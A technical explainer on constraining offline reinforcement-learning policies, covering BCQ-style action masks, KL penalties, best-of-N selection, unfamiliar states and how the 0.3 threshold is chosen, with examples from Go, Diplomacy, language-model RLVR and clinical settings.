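The best-known example of a good but rare action comes from the board game Go. On move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge of the board. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, commentators first took this for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win, and the program's own policy network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand.

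If the most likely move had a probability of 0.5, move 37 had a ratio of 0.0002, so only a threshold below that, about 1/1,500 of the usual 0.3, would have let it through. The exact probability of the most likely move hardly matters, because about 325 points on the board were empty. That move therefore had a probability of at least about 1/325, and the ratio was at most about 0.03, still well below 0.3.

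The softer restrictions would also have made the move unlikely. Best-of-32 would have included it among the candidates 0.3% of the time. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if we again assume a probability of 0.5 for the most likely move, the unfamiliar move would have needed an estimated chance of winning about 85 percentage points higher than the most likely move's.

AlphaGo did use a policy trained on human games, but only to guide its search. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the usual rule for such a search. At each position it next explores the move with the highest

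Q + c · G · √N/(n + 1)

where G is the human-trained probability, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. With c = 2 and G = 0.0001, the bonus for an untried move is 0.002 after 100 passes, 0.02 after 10,000 and 0.2 after a million. A rare move can therefore get a trial if the search is long enough, and after that its measured value matters more and more. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that nothing in the published description guarantees a trial for every legal move, so the search might have missed this one.

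AlphaGo could check the move's value in two ways that an offline learner can't. It knew the rules of Go exactly, so it could simulate many continuations before playing the move. Its value network had also learned from games the program played against itself, which provided new evidence about positions that people rarely reach. An offline learner has only its estimate of the move's value. If it allowed every move with a ratio above 0.0002, it would admit many moves that people avoid because they are bad, and it couldn't find out which one was the exception. Move 37 shows that a mask can exclude an excellent action, but one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

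### When other people have to respond

Self-play is a reliable check in Go because the game has two players with opposite interests. Such games have a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play can find it without human data. The board game Diplomacy lacks this property because its seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe but have to cooperate to make progress. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk, so they signal only through their moves. A player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares, so the average score is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

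In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, because an action combines orders for all of the player's units. To narrow these down, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to imitate players in 46,148 online games, as described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. On each turn, their program, SearchBot, searches only the actions that this policy rates as most likely, usually five times as many actions as the player has units. It then looks one turn ahead for a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Restricting the actions in this way works like a strict mask, except that the cut-off depends on an action's rank instead of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action.

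SearchBot scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 players on the website. Against six copies of an older imitation program, it scored 51.1%, while its imitation policy scored 20.2% without search. Even when the search considered only two candidate actions, it did far better than the policy alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better among moves that people often make. However, SearchBot, like AlphaGo, could use the rules to look ahead.

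In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human data, entirely by having it play against itself. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, which is below average, but one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%.

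DORA had apparently learned a style that works well when the other players share it. When two units attack together, one moves and the other supports, and their orders must match exactly. Either assignment of roles works if everyone expects it, but a player who expects the opposite one fails. Two DORAs trained from different random starting points were also incompatible, and each scored 7.5% or less when playing among six copies of the other.

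Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that took its candidate actions from a fixed human-imitating policy and learned only new values through self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. This version did best when they never updated the candidates, so in this case restricting it to familiar actions improved its play among human-like opponents.

A penalty can serve the same purpose. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, searches for good moves with a penalty of λ times its policy's KL divergence from the imitation policy. In a pool of eight different programs, piKL scored 32.9%, a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%, and imitation alone scored 7.9%. Both searches considered at most the 30 most likely human moves, which may be why the penalty added so little to the score. The penalty made a larger difference to how well the program predicted human moves. At a higher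 λ, piKL predicted them as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. In chess and Go, search with the right weight on a human-trained policy predicted human moves better than the policy alone and beat it in more than 85% of games.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then used the penalty during self-play as well. Their program, Diplodocus, models players as following human habits to different degrees, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own actions with λ = 0.0001. At this setting, an action 1,000 times rarer than another in human play becomes equally likely if its expected score is only 0.07 percentage points higher. At λ = 0.1, its score would need to be 69 points higher. Diplodocus therefore has considerable freedom to depart from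 human play, although it models most other players as staying close to it.

The researchers trained two versions with different values of λ. They tested both against a varied population of programs and in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people. The table gives average scores in per cent, including those of BRBot, which learned the best response to the imitation policy.

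| Program | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 |
| BRBot | 18 | 23 |
| DORA | 13 | 13 |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength. With only 50 games for each program and standard errors of 3 or 4 points, the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Starting from human data was also not enough by itself. A program that started from the imitation policy and could then move away from it scored 15%, while one whose candidates stayed fixed during training scored 20%.

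DORA's values may have been accurate for games among copies of itself, but they were wrong for games with people. Scarce data did not cause this harm, because DORA had as much experience as its developers chose to generate. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local conventions even if it found a different solution in simulation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* applies the same remedy to play with human partners.

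That 2022 paper uses one cloned policy as a fixed anchor to stop play from drifting away from human conventions. The argument for anchoring is weaker when nobody has to respond to the agent's actions. For example, a drug's effect on a patient doesn't depend on whether doctors usually prescribe it.

### Can language models learn what they would never sample?

A related dispute concerns language models trained to solve mathematics and programming problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Many researchers expected models to discover new ways of reasoning through this training, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes models better at finding solutions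 they could already produce.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

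Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Their training runs had no penalty for diverging from the base model, so a penalty can't explain the limit. When they added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell much further. Training on worked answers from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

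Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a base model has many chances to produce in hundreds of attempts. They therefore counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, the training makes correct reasoning more likely on average.

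Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one sound solution for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues' proof also assumes that each group of answers contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't cover problems that the model never solves. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which questions models could solve before and after training. They found that more questions went from having a verified correct answer to having none than the reverse.

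*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to how common training methods score answers. These methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and eight answers per group, this happens 99.2% of the time. The effect is similar to that of a mask, although no rule forbids the rare solution.

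To address this, they added a little outside data. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. So good solutions existed outside what the base models sampled, but the models needed a teacher to reach them. This doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning could find them alone. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which it extended what models could solve, and note that most research on the question has used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

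### Relaxing the restriction once trials are possible

Many engineers train a program on fixed records, then let it keep learning in use (online fine-tuning). A strict mask is harder to justify at this stage because the program can try an overrated action and correct its estimate. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* presents this view.

A 2025 paper trains a robot with an imitation penalty, then drops the penalty for fine-tuning on the grounds that it may hinder adaptation.

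A fixed mask would prevent much of this learning. Suppose that E in the five-action example really is worth 12, and that engineers repeatedly retrain the cloned policy on the program's latest decisions. Best-of-32 takes E in 27.5% of decisions at first. After one retraining, E's cloned probability is about 27.5%, and the program takes it almost every time. With a mask at τ = 0.3, the program never tries E, so E disappears from the new data unless engineers lower the threshold or add deliberate exploration. If E instead causes injuries, best-of-32 would also reveal that, but only after some injuries had occurred.

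In simulated tasks, the gains from fine-tuning can be large. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports that a million steps of fine-tuning raised Best-of-N's average success rate across ten tasks from 61.9% to 76.3%, and its success rate in a giant maze from zero to 93.3%. The average for a simpler Gaussian policy rose only from 61.5% to 62.9%, because it improved greatly in the giant maze but fell from 97.3% to 33.3% on one puzzle.

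Performance can also get worse before it improves. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning made the policy worse in almost all cases. In one Hopper run extended to a million steps, performance dropped sharply, recovered, and ended above its starting point. Such a drop only wastes time in a simulator, but in a hospital, patients treated before the policy recovered would receive worse care.

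Some methods try to avoid the drop by loosening the restriction gradually or preparing the value function. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) keeps the penalty during fine-tuning and limits how far the policy can move from its pretrained version. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function for the new data. An untrained value function would disrupt early learning, so the method first trains it on the old records and a small sample of new experience.

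How much to relax the mask seems to depend on how the pretrained policy compares with the recorded behaviour. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning should preserve whichever of the two is better, while leaving room to learn. Their results strongly agreed with this principle in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted it in three. If the pretrained policy already outperforms the recorded behaviour, there is therefore more reason to stay close to that policy than to the records.

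## Unfamiliar states: whether the mask still protects

The mask depends on the cloned policy, which learned from the same records as the value function. In a state unlike those in the records, the clone's probabilities may be as unreliable as the value estimates they are meant to check. How much this matters depends on how often a program reaches such states and what it does there.

### An unsure clone and an overconfident one

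Suppose a patient has a combination of conditions that the hospital has never recorded, and the clone gives five treatments probabilities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. The ratio of the lowest probability to the highest is 0.18/0.22, or 0.82, so a mask with τ = 0.3 permits all five. The program picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, just as it would with no mask, although no record of a similar patient supports any of the estimates. Forbidding even the least likely treatment would require a τ of at least 0.82, and with a threshold that high the program would do little more than imitate in familiar states.

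The softer restrictions fail in the same way. Under a KL penalty with β = 3, the least likely treatment is chosen over the most likely one if its estimated value is just 0.6 higher. With best-of-10, the least likely treatment is among the candidates 86% of the time.

A neural network can also give one action a high probability when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the clone gives one treatment a probability of 0.92 and the other four 0.02 each, and the likeliest treatment is a mistake. The others have a ratio of about 0.02, so the mask permits only the mistake. The mask then does harm if the value function correctly ranks another treatment higher, because it blocks that choice. Similarly, if the recorded drivers always kept to the middle of the lane and the car drifts towards the kerb, the clone may give almost all the probability to going straight on. The mask could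 then forbid the sharp turn that would bring the car back.

Neither failure produces a warning, because the relative mask permits the most likely action even in a meaningless state. But Ni and colleagues' definition of support and Liu and colleagues' joint filter can both leave no permitted action, which at least shows that the state is unfamiliar.

### Drift and changes in the world

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces unfamiliar, or "out of distribution" (OOD), states to three sources. The policy may take unfamiliar actions that lead to them, chance may produce an unusual starting state or a rare outcome of a familiar action, or something outside the system may disturb it, such as wind or a person bumping into a robot. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) also separates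 the policy's own actions from chance. It leaves chance outside its scope but notes that it matters in real applications.

A mask can reduce only the drift that the program's own choices cause, and even small departures from the data can add up. In their later work on neighbourhood constraints, Mao and colleagues consider a policy whose actions stay within a distance ε of recorded ones. They prove that some policy using only recorded actions visits nearly the same states, with a difference (as a share of time) of at most

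γ · K · ε / (2(1 − γ))

where K limits how strongly a change in the action can change what happens next. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.5, so in the worst case the two policies could spend half their time in different states.

A program can copy the records perfectly and still fail if the world changes. Suppose a supplier doubles the strength of a drug and the hospital's system doesn't record this. The patient's state looks familiar, the clone and the value function both favour the usual dose, and the mask permits it. Even a perfect test for unfamiliar states would miss the change. Only the patients' reactions would reveal it, and a clone that uses only the current state would go on permitting the usual dose. This is a reason to let a policy take recent history into account. Ni and colleagues propose policies that adapt during use from past states, actions and (where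 available) rewards, with no lasting change to the network.

### New game levels and new shopping tasks

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well offline methods perform in situations absent from their data. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates endless levels with different layouts and backgrounds. For each game, they trained an agent by trial and error on 200 levels and recorded a million of its decisions. They then trained six methods on the recordings, including cloning and the discrete version of BCQ, and tested them on levels that were not in the data. For BCQ, the researchers tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and chose 0.5. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

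| Game | Cloning, recorded levels | Cloning, new levels | BCQ, recorded levels | BCQ, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 8.28 | 7.02 |
| Chaser | 5.60 | 4.62 | 4.37 | 4.05 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.78 | 2.48 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 8.30 | 1.46 |
| Starpilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 25.94 | 22.21 |

Cloning beat BCQ on new levels in 14 of the 16 games. This is weaker evidence against the mask than it appears, because cloning also won on the recorded levels in the same 14 games. On new levels, BCQ kept a larger share of its recorded-level score than cloning did in seven games and a smaller share in nine. BCQ's main difficulty therefore seems to have been learning from many levels at once. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with data of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning roughly matched or beat cloning in most games. With mixed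 data from 200 levels, cloning again beat BCQ on new levels in 12 games.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline methods avoid actions they did not see in training and so make poor choices in new states, while cloning picks the action that suits the most similar recorded state. This doesn't fully explain BCQ's results, because the mask always permits the clone's most likely action. If BCQ's clone was as good as the separate one, BCQ can have done worse only where its value function rated another permitted action higher. At τ = 0.5, no other action is permitted when the most likely one has a probability above two-thirds, since the others share less than a third. Any such harm must therefore have come from states where the clone gave no action a probability above two-thirds, as in the first example above. Alternatively, BCQ's clone may have been worse, perhaps because it trained alongside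 a value function, and the experiments don't separate these two explanations.

The second test used WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products. The program has to buy an item that fits an instruction, such as to find an easy-to-use blue electric foot grinder for under $50. After training on 398 human demonstrations, cloning scored higher on average than BCQ and CQL on both familiar and new instructions. BCQ made perfect purchases slightly more often on familiar instructions, but cloning made them most often on new ones. In a further test with data from an imitation policy, the researchers tried ten BCQ thresholds between 0.01 and 0.9. The best was 0.9, the closest to pure imitation, which suggests that the value function added little.

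More varied data helped every method. Mediratta and colleagues kept the Procgen data at a million decisions but spread them over as many as 100,000 levels, an average of ten decisions per level, and scores on new levels rose substantially. Ten times as much data from the original 200 levels raised scores only slightly. A rule that counted records of each exact state would have rated the more varied data as worse, although programs trained on it scored higher on new levels.

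An earlier result is more favourable to value-based learning. Kumar et al. (2023), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, found that networks trained with offline Q-learning on varied data transferred rapidly to new games and learned quickly on new variations of old ones. But a program that learns quickly in a new setting may still make dangerous choices at first.

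### Errors in the states that a policy reaches

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, investigated whether offline learning is limited most by the value function, the step that turns values into a policy (policy extraction), or the policy's choices in the new states it reaches in use. In 15,488 training runs across eight environments, they varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately.

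The study compared three ways of extracting a policy from learned values, namely weighted imitation (as in implicit Q-learning), maximising Q with an imitation penalty (as in TD3+BC), and best-of-N. The choice often mattered more than how the program had learned its values. Maximising with a penalty matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data and the same value-learning method, weighted imitation scored 99, the penalty method 191 and best-of-N 140. In one large maze, best-of-N did best, scoring 24 against 12 for weighted imitation and 17 for the penalty method. All these tests had continuous actions. With a short list of actions, a masked program picks directly from the Q-values, so it has no separate extraction step that could go wrong.

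The findings about new states are more relevant to masks. Park and colleagues measured each policy's error, defined as the distance between its actions and those of a near-optimal expert, in the training states, held-out states from the same data, and states the policy itself reached. They then let policies trained on fixed data continue learning by trial and error. In many tasks, performance rose and the error in reached states fell, while the other two errors hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that policies trained with current methods may already act about as well as they can in familiar states, and that performance often depends on how the policy generalises to new ones. Distance from one expert's actions is a crude measure where several actions are equally good, but it tracked performance closely.

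They also trained clones on the same maze data with two versions of the robot's coordinates. Each version could be converted exactly into the other, so both contained the same information. The two clones had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but one made much smaller errors in the states it reached and performed substantially better. An engineer who tested a mask's clone only on held-out records could therefore miss a serious weakness.

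Park and colleagues recommend collecting data from a wider range of states, even at the cost of worse actions. When they added noise to an expert's actions, the data covered more states and the resulting policies generally improved. Their other remedy is to adjust each action while the policy is in use:

adjusted action = a + β · (slope of Q with respect to a)

This moves the action towards higher estimated values, even in new states, where those estimates are least reliable according to the argument for a mask. The adjustment and a variant that keeps training the policy during use both beat implicit Q-learning and best-of-N in many tasks. Q was therefore often useful in states where the policy had gone wrong, so estimates outside the data are not all worthless. But the tests used the same mazes and robots as the data, so most of the new states probably came from drift rather than a change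 in the world. The researchers also measured average performance, which can hide a rare disaster.

### Caution in equivalent situations

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that performance in new situations depends less on the amount of caution, which loosening a mask or penalty would reduce, than on whether the caution is the same in equivalent situations. In their test, a two-jointed arm has to bring its hand to a central target. Its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target, so the correct joint movements are the same at every position. They trained networks on deliberately lowered values at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested them at other positions. The best possible return was about 1.

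| Largest reduction in value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reduction at equivalent positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different reductions at equivalent positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Even a reduction ten times as large as the largest return did no harm when the network learned it consistently. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide networks, provided the best action's value stays far enough above those of the other actions.

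Real data are seldom symmetrical. If people usually approached an object from the left, a mask may forbid the mirror-image movement from the right because it is rare. Adding rotated copies of the data can help. Implicit Q-learning scored 0.49 in the test when it used expert data from only one shoulder position. Adding rotated copies raised this to 0.94, and training the policy to give the same output for the original and the copy raised it to 0.98. With poor data, the three scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. Weltevrede and colleagues did not test a mask, but engineers could train a clone the same way so that a mask would permit the same actions in equivalent states. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and their evidence comes from one simulated task.

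A method that is cautious about actions can also fail badly when the task moves to a new region. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) trained soft-robot controllers to reach targets on the left of the workspace, then tested them on 500 points that included unseen targets on the right. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) reached only 33.2% of the targets and did worse than behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and the paper's new method.

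### Steering back to familiar states

Typical offline training never teaches a policy what to do outside the recorded states. Mao, Wang and their co-authors address this with SCAS, which trains the policy to return to familiar states, preferably valuable ones. It takes a recorded state s and the state s′ that followed, and adds random noise to s to make an unfamiliar state ŝ. A second network, M, learns from the records to predict the next state. Training then adjusts the policy π to increase the average of

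exp(α · (V(s′) − V(s))) · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

The first factor gives more weight to returning to valuable states. At α = 1, a recorded step that raises the value by 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that lowers it by 1. The second factor is larger when the policy's action in ŝ is more likely to lead to s′.

Earlier methods steered the program towards familiar states without considering their value, so they could return it to a bad situation just because that situation was common. They also needed CQL to discourage unfamiliar actions. According to Mao and colleagues, SCAS does both jobs. If actions have predictable results and no noise is added, the best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

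π_b(a|s) · exp(α · V(next state))

where π_b is the behaviour policy. As with a KL penalty, the policy never takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, but a rare action can still win if V is too high for the state it leads to.

In a test on a simulated running robot, SCAS stayed almost entirely within the recorded states, while CQL and TD3+BC tended to reach unfamiliar states with extremely low values. SCAS was also more robust when the researchers disturbed the environment. Because it trains on slightly altered versions of recorded states, it is better suited to a robot that someone has nudged than to one in a new building. M learned from the old records, so the predicted route back may be wrong if the robot now carries a heavy load.

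*RAD* (2025) instead retrieves promising target states from the records while the agent is in use and guides the agent towards them. In one test, the agent started from states that a random policy had recorded. In another, the researchers removed a region of a maze from the training data and started the agent there, and RAD performed better than its competitors. Both approaches need a route back to familiar states, and a mask with an overconfident clone could block the first step of that route.

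### Detecting unfamiliar states

Another remedy is to check whether the state is familiar before applying the mask, and to hand control to a safer fallback if it isn't. This needs a separate model, because the clone describes only which actions are likely in a given state. *Beyond Penalization* trains one diffusion model on recorded actions and a second on recorded states. The second learns to recover states from noisy versions of them, and a large recovery error could serve as a warning that a state is unfamiliar. Detecting such states has become a research subject of its own, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) is one recent attempt to make detection more rigorous.

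When unfamiliar states are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of familiar states. In 1,000 decisions, it raises on average about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. This may be acceptable if the fallback is to ask a physician, but less so if it is to stop a production line. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also begin to ignore them.

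The fallback must also be safe in the unfamiliar state. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car on a motorway may cause a crash by stopping, and withholding treatment may harm a patient. Falling back on the cloned policy would not help, because its predictions are also unreliable in that state.

### Calibrating the clone

A clone is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people take the actions. For example, among all the cases where it gives an action a 30% chance, people should take that action 30% of the time. A common way to correct an overconfident network is to divide its raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose T on held-out records. A ratio r between two probabilities then becomes r^(1/T), so an action passes the mask exactly when

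r > τ^T

With T = 2, a threshold of 0.3 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.09 on the original probabilities. This kind of calibration is therefore equivalent to changing τ in every state. In the overconfident example above, T would have to exceed 3.2 before the mask permitted the other treatments. That is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.02, which would also admit many rare actions in familiar states.

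Better calibration in unfamiliar states would not solve the problem alone either. A well-calibrated clone would spread its probabilities evenly in such states, so the relative mask would permit almost every action, which is the first failure again.

The mask therefore needs a measure of uncertainty that makes it stricter, and several separately trained clones could provide one. Suppose there are five actions and two clones. One clone gives action A a probability of 0.92, the other gives action B 0.92, and each gives 0.02 to every other action. The averages are 0.47 for A and B and 0.02 for the rest, which is also what both clones might report in a familiar state where people choose A and B equally often. The pessimistic rule of Cohen and colleagues distinguishes the two cases by using the lowest probability that any model gives to each action. These minimums add up to 0.10 when the clones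 disagree and to 1 when they agree, so a low total could trigger the fallback. But if the clones were all trained on the same drivers, none of whom ever came near the kerb, they may all give going straight on a probability close to 1 when the car is near it, and the total would stay high.

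## How the threshold is chosen

Calibrating the clone has the same effect as changing τ, so engineers can't use calibration to choose τ. They usually take the value from earlier work, or try a few values and keep the one that seems best. Theoretical formulas exist for a related threshold, based on counts of records, but they require far more data than anyone has. Medical researchers have an extra reason to restrict a policy, because they can't use clinicians' records to evaluate a policy whose decisions would have been very different from the clinicians'.

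### Where 0.3 came from

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues introduced τ = 0.3 in their Atari tests and used it for all nine games after minimal tuning. Their explanation of the rule gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5. Using one value with so little tuning was reasonable because they wanted to compare algorithms under equal conditions. They also kept the penalty weight in KL-control the same in every game.

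Software libraries then made the value a default. In Tianshou, a reinforcement-learning library, the threshold defaults to 0.3, and the documentation refers to the 2019 paper. Other defaults also match the Atari tests, including a discount factor of 0.99 and updating the target network every 8,000 steps. An early version of d3rlpy, a library for offline learning, has the same default threshold and the paper's learning rate. Its name for the threshold is "action flexibility", although a higher value permits fewer actions.

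Whether 0.3 is strict or lenient depends on how the data arose. Suppose the behaviour policy picks at random among all A actions in a share ε of its decisions, and otherwise takes its preferred action. Each of the other actions then has a ratio of

ε / (A · (1 − ε) + ε)

With six actions, this ratio exceeds 0.3 only if ε is above 72%. If the clone is accurate, a mask with τ = 0.3 therefore permits only the preferred action when ε is below 72%, and every action when ε is above it. In the Atari data, the ratio would have been about 0.03, so thresholds of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 would have produced the same mask wherever the clone had learned the agent's preference. BCQ's success on those games is therefore little evidence for 0.3 in particular.

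The threshold may matter even less when the data are random. Kim and Ankireddy (2023), in *Learning RL-Policies for Joint Beamforming Without Exploration*, applied the relative rule to mobile networks, where a program adjusts the power and direction of signals from several base stations. They started from the settings of earlier algorithms and chose their own mostly by heuristics. Their data set contained 20,000 decisions made uniformly at random, so an accurate clone would rate all the actions as equally likely, and any threshold below 1 would permit them all. The program eventually did about as well as one that learned by trial and error, but if the clone was accurate, the mask contributed nothing to this result.

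### What sweeps of τ show

Researchers who tried several thresholds have settled on different values. Garg, Gupta and colleagues tested five in a program that recommends items to shoppers (*Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation*, 2020). The table shows their choices, the best value on a later collection of Atari data, and the values from tests by Mediratta and colleagues on Procgen and WebShop.

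| Data | Thresholds tried | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of an online shop, 6,666 items | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Simulated recommendations, 200 items | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Atari, later collection | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 |
| Procgen | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| WebShop, data from an imitation policy | ten values from 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.9 |

The same threshold value can also be used in different rules. In the rule as Garg and colleagues write it, an item's probability under the cloned policy must itself exceed the threshold, without first being divided by the probability of the most likely item. At most three items can then pass at a threshold of 0.3, and at most one at 0.5.

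A sweep also needs a way to compare the resulting policies without deploying them all. Garg and colleagues chose the settings with the highest average estimated value on held-out data. This criterion is questionable for a mask, because the mask is meant to guard against estimates that are too high. In the five-action example, it would select the loosest threshold, which permits E, even if E's estimate of 12 was an artefact.

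In the recommendation tests, the criterion worked better than this suggests, since it didn't simply select the lowest threshold. For the researchers' own algorithm, average estimated value had a correlation of 0.94 with the purchase rate, while recall, a common measure of how well a program predicts the items people go on to choose, had a correlation of only 0.17. For ordinary BCQ, recall had the higher correlation in three of four comparisons. A model trained on earlier logs from the same shop simulated the purchases, so the tests don't show how well either measure predicts the behaviour of real shoppers.

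In the same experiments, the benefit of a mask depended on the value function. With ordinary Q-learning, adding the mask raised the purchase rate from 4.8% to 13.3%. With a value function that estimates the distribution of returns instead of only the average, the rate was 23.5% without the mask and 24.1% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A threshold tuned for one value function may therefore be too strict for a better one.

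Most sweeps cover only a few fairly high values. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for data from 200 or 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, and added runs at 0.3 and 0.4 for 5,000 patients. The researchers note that a higher threshold leaves BCQ with less data to learn from. A sweep that starts at 0.1 can't show whether much rarer actions are worth permitting. In the five-action example, it would never permit E, so it would give no evidence on whether E's high estimate was right.

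### What the theory would require

The SPIBB guarantee limits the possible loss, ζ, for a given count threshold N∧. Solving it for N∧, without relying on any estimated improvement, gives

N∧ = 32V² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

Wienhöft and colleagues apply this to an environment with four actions and a maximum return of 1. They set γ at 0.95 and require a 90% probability (δ = 0.1) that the new policy's return is no more than 0.1 below the old one's. With 100 states, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 78.3. SPIBB would therefore need about 100 million records of a state-action pair before it could freely change that action's probability in that state.

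Their own bound replaces the logarithm with log(8 · S² · A² / δ), which is 16.4 here, reducing the requirement to about 21 million. Another version calculates the uncertainty in each transition probability more exactly and reduces the requirement to about 16 million.

Much of this data requirement comes from covering the worst case. For a single decision with outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, shows that 150 records are enough to estimate an action's average outcome to within 0.1 with 90% probability. SPIBB's formula has to allow for errors that build up over a long series of decisions, which alone multiplies the number of records required by 400. It also has to hold for all states and actions at once, however they are connected.

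The main experiments by Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 20 instead. They treat N∧ as a setting that an engineer should make large enough for safety and small enough to allow improvement. In their grid of 25 squares, with N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the loss only to 126 minus the estimated improvement, although no return can exceed 1. The evidence that a threshold of 20 is safe there therefore comes entirely from the experiments. A competing method, which uses a statistical lower bound on the new policy's performance, did best in the same grid with δ = 0.9, where its guarantee holds with only 10% probability.

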